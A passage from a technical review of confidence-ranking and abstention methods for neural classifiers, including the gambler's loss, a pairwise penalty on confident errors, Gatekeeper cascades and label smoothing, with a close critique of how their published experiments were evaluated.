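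The results with a fixed payoff were mixed. In a demonstration on MNIST with 80% of the labels corrupted, an ordinary network memorised the whole training set and got 19% of the test images right, while the gambler's loss reached 76%. In the paper's main comparison at the same noise level, the gambler's loss averaged 46.7% accuracy, against 21.7% for cross-entropy. Across that comparison's 12 combinations of dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews) and noise level, the fixed-payoff loss had higher average accuracy in six, tied in one and was less accurate in five. It helped most at the highest noise levels.

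A payoff that adapts to each example did much better, with higher average accuracy than cross-entropy in all 12 combinations, though by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. On MNIST with 80% noise it reached 95.0%. The rule sets

o = (sum of the class outputs)² / (sum of their squares)

This equals m when the class outputs are all equal and falls towards 1 as one class dominates. It removes the cause of the early collapse, because at o = m the loss does not push an untrained network towards abstaining. If the payoff is treated as a constant within each training step, the abstention logit rises only when the label's share of the class probability is lower than the average share it would have if labels were drawn from the network's own class probabilities. The network then starts to abstain on examples whose labels it gave a low probability, but only after it has learned enough to make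 predictions.

Stopping early helped as well. With noisy labels, the training loss falls quickly, levels off once the network has learned the correct labels, and falls again as the network memorises the wrong ones. The ideal solution gives the height of this plateau in terms of the payoff and the share of correct labels, so a user who knows that share can stop there without a validation set. On MNIST with half the labels corrupted, this rule stopped training after an average of 18 epochs at 98.0% accuracy. Cross-entropy training with a stopping rule based on validation accuracy ran for 115 epochs and reached 79.7%.

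## How penalties on confident errors work

The gambler's loss scores each training example separately, but ranking predictions by confidence requires comparing examples. Xin and colleagues therefore add to the ordinary loss a penalty computed on pairs of examples. The penalty does not slow the network after training.

### The pairwise penalty

A network learns from small groups of examples called batches and adjusts its weights after each one. In every batch, the regulariser pairs each wrong answer i with each right answer j and compares their softmax responses, written conf below:

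loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ max(0, confᵢ − confⱼ)²

The sum covers all such pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pair adds nothing if the right answer has the higher confidence, and otherwise adds the square of the difference between the two confidences. Xin and colleagues used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5, depending on the model.

The penalty is a smooth substitute for RPP. If each squared gap were replaced with 1, the sum would be the number of misranked pairs, which RPP divides by n². Training can't lower that number directly, because a tiny change in confidence usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the count provides no gradient. The squared gap provides one whenever a pair is misranked.

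However, the penalty does not always track RPP. One pair misranked by 0.4 adds 0.16 to the penalty, while ten pairs misranked by 0.1 add only 0.10 in total, although they count ten times as much in RPP. Halving every difference in confidence cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the ranking. The penalty falls to zero if all answers have the same confidence, which would make the score useless. Cross-entropy counteracts this because it keeps raising the probability of the true class on every example.

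Xin and colleagues tried two definitions of a wrong answer. The current-error version uses the network's prediction at that step of training. The history version uses each example's average error since training began, a fraction from 0 to 1. It sorts the batch by this average and pairs each of the worst 20% of examples with each of the other 80%. This split imitates the current-error version, in which the network got roughly a fifth of the training examples wrong. In a batch of 32, six hard examples and 26 easy ones make 156 pairs. To keep the averages up to date, Xin and colleagues recorded the errors on the whole training set ten times per epoch. Taken literally, this adds ten prediction-only passes over the data for each training pass.

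### Which confidences rise and which fall

For example, a batch of four might have right answers at confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong ones at 0.8 and 0.7. The right answer at 0.9 is above both errors, so its two pairs add nothing to the penalty. The right answer at 0.6 is below both, so its pairs add (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, for a total penalty of 0.05 before weighting by λ. Two of the four pairs are misranked, so the RPP is 2/16 = 0.125 and the refinement is 0.5, the level of a random score.

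The slope in the table is the derivative of the penalty with respect to each confidence. Training moves against the slope, so a confidence with a positive slope falls. The last column shows one step of size 0.25, as if training could adjust the confidences directly.

| Answer | Confidence | Slope of the penalty | Confidence after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
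| Wrong | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Right | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0.75 |

After the step, both right answers are above both wrong ones, so refinement is 1. Average confidence is still 0.75 because, for each misranked pair, the penalty lowers the wrong answer's confidence and raises the right answer's by the same amount. The slopes always add up to zero, so the method reorders confidence rather than simply reducing it. It does not correct overconfidence itself. If every error had a confidence of 0.95 and every right answer 0.96, the penalty would be zero.

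The penalty pushes the two confidences equally, but training adjusts the logits, and the pushes on those are unequal. A small change in the predicted class's logit changes the confidence by conf × (1 − conf) times as much, a factor of 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. Suppose an error has a confidence of 0.99 and a right answer has 0.6. Before weighting, the penalty pushes the right answer's logit up by 0.187 and the error's logit down by 0.008. The method therefore has little direct effect on the most confident errors and works mainly by raising the confidence of the right answers below them. Cross-entropy doesn't have this weakness, because it pushes the same wrong logit down by 0.99.

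With two classes, lowering confidence in a wrong answer is the same as raising the probability of the right one. The penalty's gradient on each example therefore points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient, and the penalty only changes how much weight each example gets. This reweighting can change the predictions as well as their ranking. With more classes, the same is true for right answers, but on a wrong answer the penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of which one belongs to the true class.

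The extra weight may be small. If the code sums both parts of the loss, as the formula does, a λ of 0.05 adds 0.007 to the push of 0.4 that cross-entropy already gives the right answer at 0.6 in the batch of four. Xin and colleagues used this λ for BERT-base, a language model, but they trained it in batches of 32, which contain many more pairs.

### How many pairs a batch contains

A batch of b examples has b(b − 1) ordered pairs. If the network gets a share e of its training examples wrong and the batch is a random draw, the chance that the first example of a pair is wrong and the second right is e(1 − e). On average, then, the number of pairs the regulariser can use is

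b(b − 1) × e(1 − e)

With a batch of 8 and an error rate of 5%, this comes to about 2.7 pairs. At an error rate of 1%, it comes to 0.55 pairs, and 92% of batches contain no errors.

| Training error | Pairs in a batch of 8 | Batches of 8 without an error | Pairs in a batch of 32 | Batches of 32 without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 17% | 159 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 66% | 47 | 19% |
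| 1% | 0.55 | 92% | 9.8 | 72% |

Only misranked pairs contribute to the penalty, so the effective number of pairs is even smaller. If nine in ten pairs are in the right order, then with batches of 8 and a 5% error rate, there is about one misranked pair every four batches.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the batch size. Going from 8 to 32 multiplies the number of examples in a batch by 4 and the number of pairs by almost 18. If the code adds up the pairs instead of averaging them, the penalty on each example becomes more than four times as strong at the same λ, so a value that works at one batch size may not work at another.

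### Memorised training sets and wrong labels

As a network memorises its training set, the current-error version of the penalty eventually has no errors left to act on, and training returns to plain cross-entropy. The penalty therefore stops at the stage when cross-entropy makes networks overconfident. Most of its influence comes earlier, from mistakes the network would have corrected anyway, and these may have little in common with the mistakes it still makes on new inputs.

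Examples with wrong labels are among the errors that last longest in training. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the network gives the true class on 99% of the examples. It disagrees with the label on about 3% of them, and in two thirds of those cases the network is right and the label is wrong. The penalty lowers the network's confidence in these right answers. It does so often, because a network that has learned a class well tends to be confident about it, so these "errors" have higher confidence than many answers counted as right. If the network later memorises a false label, that example counts as right, and the penalty starts to raise confidence in the false answer.

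Keeping a history should help with both problems. An example that the network got wrong in many early records stays in the difficult group after the network has learned its label, so there are still pairs to penalise, and the penalty keeps confidence in a memorised false label low. The drawback is that it also keeps confidence low in answers that were hard to learn but are now right. These predictions follow from the formula. Xin and colleagues did not test the penalty on deliberately corrupted labels, and neither version was consistently better in their experiments.

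### The correctness ranking loss

A year earlier, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, had built a loss entirely on such a history. For each training example they count how often the network has got it right so far, as a share c of the times it has seen the example. For two examples with cᵢ greater than cⱼ, the correctness ranking loss is

max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (confᵢ − confⱼ))

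If the network has been right on one image 90% of the time and on another 50% of the time, their confidences should differ by at least 0.4. If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, they differ by only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3. Xin and colleagues' penalty falls to zero once the two confidences are equal, but this one requires a margin that grows with the difference in difficulty and is zero when there is no difference. A modern network gets most training images right almost throughout training, so they barely differ in difficulty, and Moon and colleagues regard ranking them against each other as meaningless.

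The method relies on the hypothesis that the share of correct predictions for an example during training is roughly proportional to the chance of classifying it correctly. In CIFAR-10 images examined after 300 epochs, those with a high share showed whole objects against a clear background, while those with a low share showed parts of objects or included unrelated things. Moon and colleagues, who made this comparison, concede that the share is not a proper statistical estimate of a probability, because the network's successive predictions on one image are not independent.

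The method adds little computation to training. The count uses only predictions that training already makes, once per image per epoch. Moon and colleagues pair each example in a batch with the next one, and the last with the first, so a batch of 128 needs 128 comparisons rather than the 8,128 needed to compare every pair.

They tested it with three networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, averaging over five runs. Average AURC was lower than with ordinary training in all nine combinations. Accuracy was higher in seven, which explains part of the improvement. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.8% while AURC fell from 0.072 to 0.062. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence of better ranking, because its AURC fell by a third, from 0.0091 to 0.0060, even though its accuracy slipped from 94.1% to 94.0%.

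Calibration error also fell in all nine combinations, though Moon and colleagues had not designed the loss to reduce it. The margin may be the reason. Although the loss only compares pairs of examples, it is zero on every pair when the network's confidence on each example equals the fraction of its predictions for that example that were correct.

The CIFAR-100 plots also bear on memorisation. The ordinary network's AURC got worse as it overfit. With the ranking loss, AURC kept improving even as the network overfit slightly, as one would expect from a penalty that still counts early errors. The advantage is smaller for ensembles, however. The ranking loss (at half its usual weight) reduced AURC by 4% for ensembles of five DenseNets on CIFAR-100, against 14% for single networks.

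### Gatekeeper

A penalty on confident errors doesn't need pairs. Gatekeeper is a loss for cascades, in which a small, cheap model answers what it can and defers the rest to a large one. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, take a small model that has finished its ordinary training and fine-tune it with

loss = (1/N) × [α × Σ (−log p_y) + (1 − α) × Σ KL(p‖U)]

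The first sum covers the examples in the batch that the small model gets right, and the second covers those it gets wrong. N is the batch size, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖U) measures how far the outputs are from uniform. It equals log m + Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where m is the number of classes, so it is 0 when all classes have the same probability and log m when one class has probability 1. For models that generate text, the loss applies the same rule to each token, the unit of text these models predict.

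The rule therefore applies ordinary cross-entropy to right answers and pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty on wrong ones. Because it treats each example separately, it lowers the model's confidence in an error even if that confidence is already below that of every right answer. Unlike both pairwise methods, it also drops cross-entropy on the wrong examples.

Suppose a three-class model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to a wrong class, 0.15 to the true class and 0.05 to the third. Cross-entropy pushes their logits by −0.80, +0.85 and −0.05, while KL(p‖U) pushes them by −0.31, +0.19 and +0.12. KL(p‖U) raises the true class only because its probability is low, and raises the third class for the same reason, so the loss doesn't train the model to give the right answer on examples it gets wrong.

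For two classes, one can work out how α shapes confidence. Suppose the model's answer on some kind of input is right with probability q. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the ideal confidence p:

p × log(p / (1 − p)) = α × q / ((1 − α) × (1 − q))

The left side increases with p and the right side with q, so answers that are more likely to be right get higher confidence at any α. But the gaps between these confidences depend on α. With α = 0.1, answers that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time get confidences of 0.57, 0.66 and 0.91. With α = 0.9, all three get confidences above 0.99999. A trained network can hardly reproduce differences that small, so a high α should do little to improve the ranking in practice.

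Experiments by Rabanser and colleagues support this. They score deferral by comparing the cascade's accuracy, over all possible shares of deferred inputs, with two reference strategies. Deferring at random scores 0, and deferring exactly the small model's mistakes before anything else scores 1. On four image datasets, low values of α gave the best deferral and the least accurate small models. High values kept accuracy close to its original level, or slightly above it, but improved deferral less. Rabanser and colleagues describe the small model as unlearning the difficult inputs and concentrating on the easy ones.

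Language models showed the same trade-off. Rabanser and colleagues had a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters defer to one with 7 billion on ARC, a set of school science questions. They report that the deferral score rose 7-fold on the easy part and 10-fold on the hard part. Since the ideal score is 1, the original small model can have scored no more than about 0.14 and 0.10, barely better than deferring at random. Such low starting scores make large multiples easier to reach.

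*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) retrains Gatekeeper on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and gives figures for each α. Its cascades defer whenever the small model's confidence is below 0.7.

| Small model | Deferral score, CIFAR-10 | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Deferral score, CIFAR-100 | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
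| Gatekeeper, α = 0.1 | 0.861 | 58.4% | 0.986 | 68.7% |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.3 | 0.788 | 87.8% | 0.804 | 70.8% |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.5 | 0.743 | 90.0% | 0.748 | 72.9% |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.7 | 0.731 | 91.0% | 0.714 | 73.7% |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.9 | 0.686 | 92.2% | 0.667 | 74.4% |
| Before Gatekeeper | 0.674 | – | 0.496 | – |

As α rises, the deferral score falls and the cascade's accuracy increases, so the setting with the best ranking gives the least accurate cascade. The most striking case is α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where the cascade gets 58.4% of images right, although the small model got 75.2% right before Gatekeeper and the large model gets 94.1%. The large model is wrong on only 5.9% of the images, so the small model must have answered at least 35.7% of all images wrongly with a confidence of 0.7 or more. A good ranking can still produce this result if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

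The deferral score doesn't show this because it compares each small model with the ideal for that model's own accuracy, so, like refinement, it can rise while the answers get worse. At α = 0.9, where the cascades are most accurate, Gatekeeper barely raises the score on CIFAR-10 (from 0.674 to 0.686) but still raises it substantially on CIFAR-100.

Both studies leave out an important control, a small model fine-tuned for just as long with ordinary cross-entropy, which would show how much of the change comes from Gatekeeper. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they compare Gatekeeper mainly with a single small model that had no further tuning. Mitra and colleagues make the same comparison after 30 additional epochs of fine-tuning with the new loss. They also don't report how much their scores vary between training runs.

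Gatekeeper's confidence training doesn't carry over well to damaged images. When Mitra and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the deferral score at α = 0.9 dropped from 0.686 to about 0.35. The large model was still more accurate than the small one (84% against 67% at the mildest noise level), but the small model's confidence no longer showed which images to defer. On sequences of gradually degrading images, the share of deferred images fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, although the small model should have deferred more.

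### Label smoothing lowers the wrong confidences

Many training recipes already include a remedy for overconfidence called label smoothing. It mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing level s of 0.1, the target becomes 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss can be written as

loss = (1 − s) × cross-entropy + s × KL(U‖p) + constant

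so it too contains a pull towards uniform outputs. Gatekeeper applies such a pull only to wrong answers, whereas label smoothing applies it to every example.

This looks harmless for ranking. If the network matched the smoothed targets perfectly, a class with true probability q would get (1 − s) × q + s/m, and answers with a higher q would still have higher confidence. But Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it makes ranking worse, and trace the damage to inputs that the network has not learned well. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing changes the push on the highest logit by

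−s × (chance that the answer is right − 1/m)

When a network is equally confident on two inputs, smoothing lowers its confidence more on the one it is more likely to get right. In a task with 1,000 classes and s = 0.1, smoothing holds back the top logit by 0.095 if the answer has a 95% chance of being right, and by 0.050 if it has a 50% chance.

On a single labelled example, label smoothing lowers the logit of the predicted class relative to the rest when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, it lowers the logit of the true class and slightly raises that of the mistaken one. In the batch of four above, the pairwise penalty would raise confidence in the doubtful right answer and lower it in both errors, whereas label smoothing would lower confidence only in the two right answers.

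Xia and colleagues trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and a third network that labels the pixels of street scenes, changing only the smoothing level. At full coverage, smoothing sometimes reduced the error rate a little. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing did more harm. A user who accepts a selective risk of at most 1% on ImageNet would get almost no answers from any of the smoothed classifiers.

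They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not been trained on, and let each network answer the 10% of images on which it was most confident. The table gives the share of those answers that were wrong, calculated from their error counts.

| Smoothing level s | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.8% | 1.4% |
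| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the common setting of 0.1 nearly triples the error rate. Most of the added errors are on sketches, where wrong answers among the 10% rise from 74 to 296, compared with a rise from 94 to 174 on photographs. This fits the explanation, since the network has learned the sketches least well. The effect is weaker on two small datasets of tabular records, which Xia and colleagues suggest are simple enough for a network to fit evenly.

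Much of the lost ranking can be recovered after training. At the same softmax response, the smoothed networks have higher top logits on their errors than on their right answers, so the logits contain information that softmax discards. Xia and colleagues use this information by subtracting the mean from the logits, dividing them by their overall size and taking the largest result as the confidence score. This brought the smoothed networks' ranking close to that of networks trained with plain cross-entropy, whose own ranking changed little.

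Many ImageNet recipes use smoothing by default because it can reduce errors at full coverage, and some papers don't mention using it. A new abstention method can therefore look better than it is when it is compared with softmax response from a smoothed network.

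## What the inventors' own experiments showed

Ziyin and colleagues introduced the gambler's loss in 2019 and tested it on photographs. Xin and colleagues introduced the pairwise penalty in 2021 and tested it on sentences. Both papers report better selective performance than an ordinary network achieves with softmax response. Neither reports results for its own method over repeated runs with new random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In both papers, accuracy at full coverage also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from abstaining better rather than from answering more accurately overall.

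### The gambler's loss on photographs

Ziyin and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the cats-and-dogs dataset, and chose the payoff by grid search. They compared their results with the figures published in *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) for the same type of network on the same datasets. A SelectiveNet has one output head for the answer and another for the decision to abstain, trained together.

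CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the published error rates convert easily into numbers of mistakes.

| Coverage | Gambler's loss | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12% (612 errors) | 6.79% (679) | 6.79% (679) |
| 80% | 0.66% (53) | 1.05% (84) | 0.86% (69) |
| 70% | 0.43% (30) | 0.42% (29) | 0.32% (22) |

At 80% coverage, the gambler's loss looks clearly better than softmax response, with 31 fewer errors on 8,000 images. At 70% coverage, the gambler's loss makes 30 errors on 7,000 images, softmax response makes 29 and SelectiveNet makes 22. Chance alone would move a count of 30 by five or six from one test set to another, so the 70% figures don't show that the gambler's loss is worse than softmax response, and they are weak evidence that SelectiveNet is better than either.

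The first row shows that the gambler's network makes 67 fewer errors even when no network abstains, so some of its lead at 80% coverage may have nothing to do with abstaining. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal starting points make the methods hard to compare, but argue that their method still gives the larger relative improvement. It does at 80% coverage, where 9% of its original errors remain, against 12% for softmax response and 10% for SelectiveNet. At 70% coverage its relative improvement is the smallest of the three, with 4.9% of errors remaining, against 4.3% for softmax response and 3.2% for SelectiveNet.

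If the 67 corrected errors were spread evenly over the confidence range, accuracy alone would explain only part of the lead at 80%. It would bring softmax response's 84 errors down to about 76, but the gambler's network made 53. Either its ranking was also better, or its corrections fell mostly on errors that the ordinary network had made with high confidence. The error rates are consistent with both explanations.

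SelectiveNet's relative improvement is even less reliable, because the full-coverage error rate it is measured from is probably that of the ordinary network. Geifman and El-Yaniv report the same full-coverage figure, 6.79% ± 0.03, for SelectiveNet, softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout, and the SelectiveNets they describe had target coverages between 70% and 95%.

### Borrowed baselines and borrowed error bars

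Ziyin and colleagues saved a good deal of computing by copying the baselines, but they left out the most useful control, an ordinary VGG-16 trained with their own code. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained for 300 epochs, halved the learning rate every 25, and shifted, flipped and rotated the training images. Differences in such details between two groups' code can easily change the error rate by a few tenths of a point, and the gap at full coverage is 0.67 points. Without the control, nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the loss.

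The cats and dogs dataset came without a fixed test set, so Geifman and El-Yaniv split it at random into 20,000 training and 5,000 test photographs. Unless a later group uses the same split, it tests on different pictures. At 80% coverage, the published error rates of 0.68% for softmax response and 0.35% for SelectiveNet amount to about 27 and 14 errors among 4,000 answers, so a few difficult photographs could change the comparison.

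The error bars for the gambler's loss and SelectiveNet also measure different things. Ziyin and colleagues estimated theirs from networks trained at neighbouring payoffs, so the spread combines the effect of changing the payoff with ordinary variation between runs. It is also centred on a payoff that did well in the search. Searching over 40 payoffs, as on CIFAR-10, gives a method 40 chances to produce an unusually good network by luck, and that network keeps its advantage on the test set even if it was chosen using separate validation data. Geifman and El-Yaniv averaged three independent runs for SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, which is a small number but the right kind of repetition for measuring variation between runs.

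One conference reviewer of Ziyin and colleagues' paper called the improvement over SelectiveNet marginal, and another wrote that the results did not beat the state of the art. The first reviewer added that SelectiveNet owes its gain to retraining for each coverage, which would make a single network trained with the gambler's loss look better by comparison.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's data give little support to that last point. They took SelectiveNets trained for one coverage and moved the threshold to reach another. The network trained for 80% had an error rate of 0.34% at 70% coverage and 2.40% at 90%, while the networks trained for those coverages had 0.32% and 2.43%. The error rate rose noticeably only when the threshold was moved a long way. The network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51% at 70% coverage, worse than softmax response. A user could therefore have covered most of this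 range with one SelectiveNet and still had a lower error rate at 70% than with the gambler's loss.

The area chair nevertheless judged the paper by Ziyin and colleagues strong, mainly because practitioners could try the method immediately and because of its link to portfolio theory. This seems fair. The CIFAR-10 results made the gambler's loss a credible alternative to a more complicated method, though they did not show that it abstains better.

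### The pairwise penalty on sentences

Xin and colleagues ran their own baselines, which removes the worst of these difficulties. They tested four language models. They trained an LSTM, an older design, from scratch and fine-tuned three pretrained models: BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, and ALBERT-base, a variant of BERT that shares parameters between layers. They trained all four for three epochs, without early stopping.

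The three tasks were MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases; QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; and MNLI, whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell of the table gives the result without the penalty, then with the current-error version, then with the history version. For MRPC the first column is F1, a score that combines precision and recall. All columns except AURC are percentages. The MNLI results are for the "matched" set, one of its two evaluation sets.

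| Model and task | Accuracy or F1 | AURC | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MRPC | 81.8 / 81.2 / 81.2 | 101.5 / 94.0 / 92.3 | 9.04 / 7.70 / 7.58 |
| LSTM, QNLI | 62.7 / 64.7 / 64.7 | 1539.1 / 1376.2 / 1368.0 | 8.99 / 8.51 / 8.42 |
| LSTM, MNLI | 65.4 / 65.5 / 65.3 | 1984.0 / 1976.0 / 1974.4 | 6.81 / 6.80 / 6.74 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 87.7 / 88.1 / 87.9 | 33.8 / 31.2 / 30.3 | 3.70 / 3.49 / 3.51 |
| BERT-base, QNLI | 91.6 / 91.9 / 91.4 | 111.9 / 100.1 / 113.9 | 1.16 / 1.08 / 1.20 |
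| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.9 / 84.6 / 84.4 | 514.8 / 479.1 / 490.7 | 2.55 / 2.39 / 2.42 |
| BERT-large, MRPC | 89.0 / 89.7 / 89.0 | 27.0 / 20.6 / 24.4 | 3.17 / 3.05 / 3.30 |
| BERT-large, QNLI | 92.0 / 91.2 / 92.1 | 105.6 / 98.2 / 99.4 | 1.06 / 1.04 / 0.94 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 86.4 / 86.5 / 85.5 | 486.1 / 417.7 / 404.9 | 2.45 / 2.17 / 2.25 |
| ALBERT-base, MRPC | 90.9 / 91.4 / 91.0 | 16.0 / 13.2 / 16.2 | 2.13 / 1.82 / 2.18 |
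| ALBERT-base, QNLI | 90.9 / 90.9 / 91.2 | 122.8 / 104.3 / 117.5 | 1.21 / 1.23 / 1.12 |
| ALBERT-base, MNLI | 84.7 / 84.7 / 84.6 | 469.3 / 451.2 / 461.1 | 2.32 / 2.25 / 2.26 |

The areas are so large because Xin and colleagues apparently sum the selective risk over every possible coverage instead of averaging it. Dividing by the number of evaluation examples puts them on the usual scale. For example, BERT-large's 27.0 on MRPC, which has about 400 evaluation examples, becomes an AURC of roughly 0.07.

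The experiments covered 16 combinations of model and evaluation set, counting both MNLI sets, and tested two versions of the penalty on each. AURC fell in 28 of the 32 comparisons. The largest drop was BERT-large's on MRPC, from 27.0 to 20.6 with the current-error version. The exceptions were small. For example, the history version raised BERT-base's AURC on QNLI from 111.9 to 113.9. RPP fell in 25 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in one. Accuracy (or F1) rose in 14, fell in 14 and did not change in four, with changes ranging from −0.9 to +2.0 points. This even split supports Xin and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty does not harm accuracy in general.

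The headline reduction in AURC of about 10% is optimistic because it uses the better of the two versions for each combination, which a user could identify only after seeing the results. The current-error version alone lowers AURC by an average of 8.5% over the same 16 combinations, and the history version by 5.9%. Picking the better of two runs would show a gain even if the penalty had no effect. For example, if AURC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5%, the lower of two results would average about 3% below the mean for a single run.

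Xin and colleagues report no run counts, seeds or error bars for these results, so each figure presumably comes from a single run. The labels of the official test sets are not public, so they evaluated on the development sets, which researchers normally use to tune settings. They also do not explain how they chose the strength of the penalty for each model. If they chose it by performance on those same development sets, the networks trained with the penalty had an advantage over the ordinary ones.

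### One confident error in a set of 400

The largest improvement comes from the smallest evaluation set, and AURC can swing a long way on one mistake there. An error in first place, with the highest confidence of all, counts against the model at every coverage. Its contribution to the summed area is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/400 ≈ 6.6

An error in last place adds 1/400 to the area. BERT-large's area on MRPC fell by 6.4, about as much as it would if one error moved from first place to last.

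In the same run, RPP fell from 3.17% to 3.05%, or by about 200 misranked pairs out of some 5,000. A single error that dropped from first place in the confidence ranking to below 200 right answers would account for all of that, and would lower the summed area by about 6. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and the small rise in F1 means that some answers changed too. But the 24% fall in AURC is poor evidence that the training method works, because one sentence pair could almost produce it alone.

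MNLI provides better evidence because each evaluation set has about 9,800 examples. On the matched set, the history version lowered BERT-large's AURC from 486.1 to 404.9, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.5%. Since accuracy fell, the improvement must have come from better ranking of the network's answers. Refinement, calculated from RPP, also rose from 0.79 to 0.82. Both versions of the penalty raised refinement by 0.01 to 0.03 for BERT-base and BERT-large on both MNLI sets.

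The results for the LSTM on QNLI were less favorable. AURC fell by 11% with either version, but accuracy rose by two points and refinement only from 0.62 to 0.63, so much of the drop in AURC could come from more accurate answers. On MNLI, the penalty barely helped the LSTM.

Even without repeated runs, the two MNLI sets give some idea of how unstable the figures are, assuming that one trained network produced both results. With the current-error version, ALBERT-base improved by 4% on the matched set and got worse by 2% on the mismatched set. Since the results can differ this much between two sets of nearly 10,000 examples, an effect of that size needs several runs to confirm it. BERT-large's gains on MNLI, between 8% and 17%, are harder to dismiss, but they too are measured against a single ordinary network, which may have turned out badly.

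### Questions with no right answer, and cascades

Xin and colleagues also tested the penalty in a setting where abstaining matters more. They removed the neutral examples from the training data for MNLI and for SST-5, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, but left them in the evaluation sets. The evaluation therefore included inputs whose correct label the model had never learned. A good confidence score should rank these examples near the bottom.

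AURC fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. For BERT-large on the matched MNLI set, the current-error version lowered it by 21%, from 1861.0 to 1476.8. The ordinary BERT-large had a much worse AURC than BERT-base (1645.4) and ALBERT-base (1579.1), despite being more accurate than both, so a single weak baseline run could have exaggerated the gain.

A second measure from the same experiment is closer to what a user would notice. Xin and colleagues labelled every answer below a confidence threshold as neutral and recorded the highest accuracy achieved with any threshold from 0.7 to 1.0. This is an upper limit, since finding the best threshold requires the true labels. For BERT-large on the matched set, this accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7% with the current-error version, even though AURC fell by 21%. Over all 18 comparisons, the average gain in accuracy was about 0.3 points.

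Their last test was a cascade in which an LSTM passed the inputs it was least confident about to BERT-base. For the same average amount of computation, the cascade was more accurate when the LSTM was trained with the history version of the penalty. But on QNLI, that LSTM was two points more accurate by itself than the one trained without it, so choosing better which inputs to pass on may not account for the whole improvement.

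### Better features or a better score

The inventors of the image methods both looked inside their networks for an explanation, but they cited opposite patterns. Ziyin and colleagues pointed to a plot in which digits formed more clearly separated groups. Geifman and El-Yaniv drew the same kind of plot for CIFAR-10 and found that SelectiveNet separated the classes of its rejected images less well than an ordinary network did. They suggested that SelectiveNet does not waste capacity on images it will reject. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different methods and the second covers only rejected images. Still, such plots are weak evidence if either more or less separation can count in a method's favour.

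Liu gives a simpler reason in the 2019 slides, which list reduced overfitting among the key messages about the gambler's loss. A network that overfits less would make fewer errors at many levels of coverage even if the abstention output added nothing to softmax response. Testing this requires training ordinary and gambler's networks with the same code over several seeds, as well as comparing the two scores as described earlier. The pairwise penalty has no extra output, so the test for it is whether AURC and refinement improve together over repeated runs. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) later attributed the gains from methods that add a selection head or an abstention output to a classifier that generalises better.

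## Comparisons with repeated runs and tuned baselines

Other groups have since compared the two methods with softmax response and other methods, usually with some tuning for every method and several training runs per result. One of these studies tested the pairwise penalty, on text, and several tested the gambler's loss, all on images or tabular data. None trained the same network with both methods.

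### Sixty trials on text

Gu and Hopkins fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Three of the tasks (MRPC, QNLI and MNLI) are the ones Xin and colleagues used. The other three involve predicting whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one text implies another. Gu and Hopkins trained on half of each training set and kept the other half for tuning and early stopping, so they used the development set only for the final scores.

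For the pairwise penalty, they tried four strengths from 0.01 to 0.5, with five runs each on three of the tasks. They chose 0.05 for its consistency because the results varied so much between runs. They then trained ten networks with different random seeds for every loss on every task.

The comparison used 60 trials, ten seeds on each of six tasks, and counted how often a method had higher refinement (the share of right-wrong pairs ranked correctly) than softmax response. The share of wins estimates the probability that the method beats softmax response on a task drawn at random from the six. For Monte Carlo dropout, the 95% confidence interval ran from 62% to 85%, consistent with about 44 wins in 60. Both versions of the dropout score, the average and the variance, performed at this level, and they improved networks trained with special losses about as much as ordinary ones.

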